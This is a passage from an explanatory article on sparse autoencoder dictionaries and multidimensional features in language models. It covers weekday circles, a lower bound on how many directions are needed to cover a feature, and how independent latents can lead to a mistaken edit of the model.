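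### Would a larger dictionary be enough?

With enough single directions, an ordinary autoencoder can approximately reconstruct any of these shapes, as the compass-like dictionary in the section on active counts showed. Splitting a weekday circle this way loses little, and separate latents are convenient for anyone who only wants to know whether a text mentions Tuesday. Engels and colleagues were also able to recover the circle's plane afterwards by grouping the latents.

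The cost rises quickly when a feature has more dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that covering a feature of q dimensions, using at most k active directions for it, takes at least

N = C · (1/ε)^((q − k)/k)

directions when k is less than q. Here ε is the largest allowed error as a fraction of the state's length, and C is a constant that depends on q and k. With ε = 0.1 and C left out, a plane covered one direction at a time takes about 10 directions. A six-dimensional feature takes about 100,000 with one active direction, 100 with two and 10 with three. With six active directions, it needs only six in total and the error is zero.

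A dictionary with 60 active latents per token could use six of them for an important feature, so the geometry doesn't require splitting that feature into thousands of pieces. But training under a sparsity limit still favors fewer active latents and more pieces, and a latent used for one of those pieces can't represent a rare feature. The roughly constant nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers is another reason to doubt that a larger dictionary alone is enough, although nobody has shown that multidimensional features cause that error.

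Approximation is also a weak standard for explaining or editing a calculation. On an ideal weekday circle, adding two days turns every day through the same angle, but seven separate latents make this look like seven unrelated facts. Someone who treats the latents as independent could also make a bad edit. Adding the Wednesday direction to a Monday state gives

u_Monday + u_Wednesday = 1.25 · u_Tuesday

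because Tuesday lies halfway between them. If the model uses the angle, as Mistral seems to, it would read the result as Tuesday. The edit works only if it also removes Monday, which is easy to see on the circle but not from the labels of the two latents.

How often this matters depends on how many such features there are. The calendar circles are the clearest examples among the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, and Engels and colleagues didn't know why they found so few. Such features may be rare, or the grouping method may have missed them. Others may have more than two dimensions, which makes them harder to recognise and means that covering them takes many single directions.
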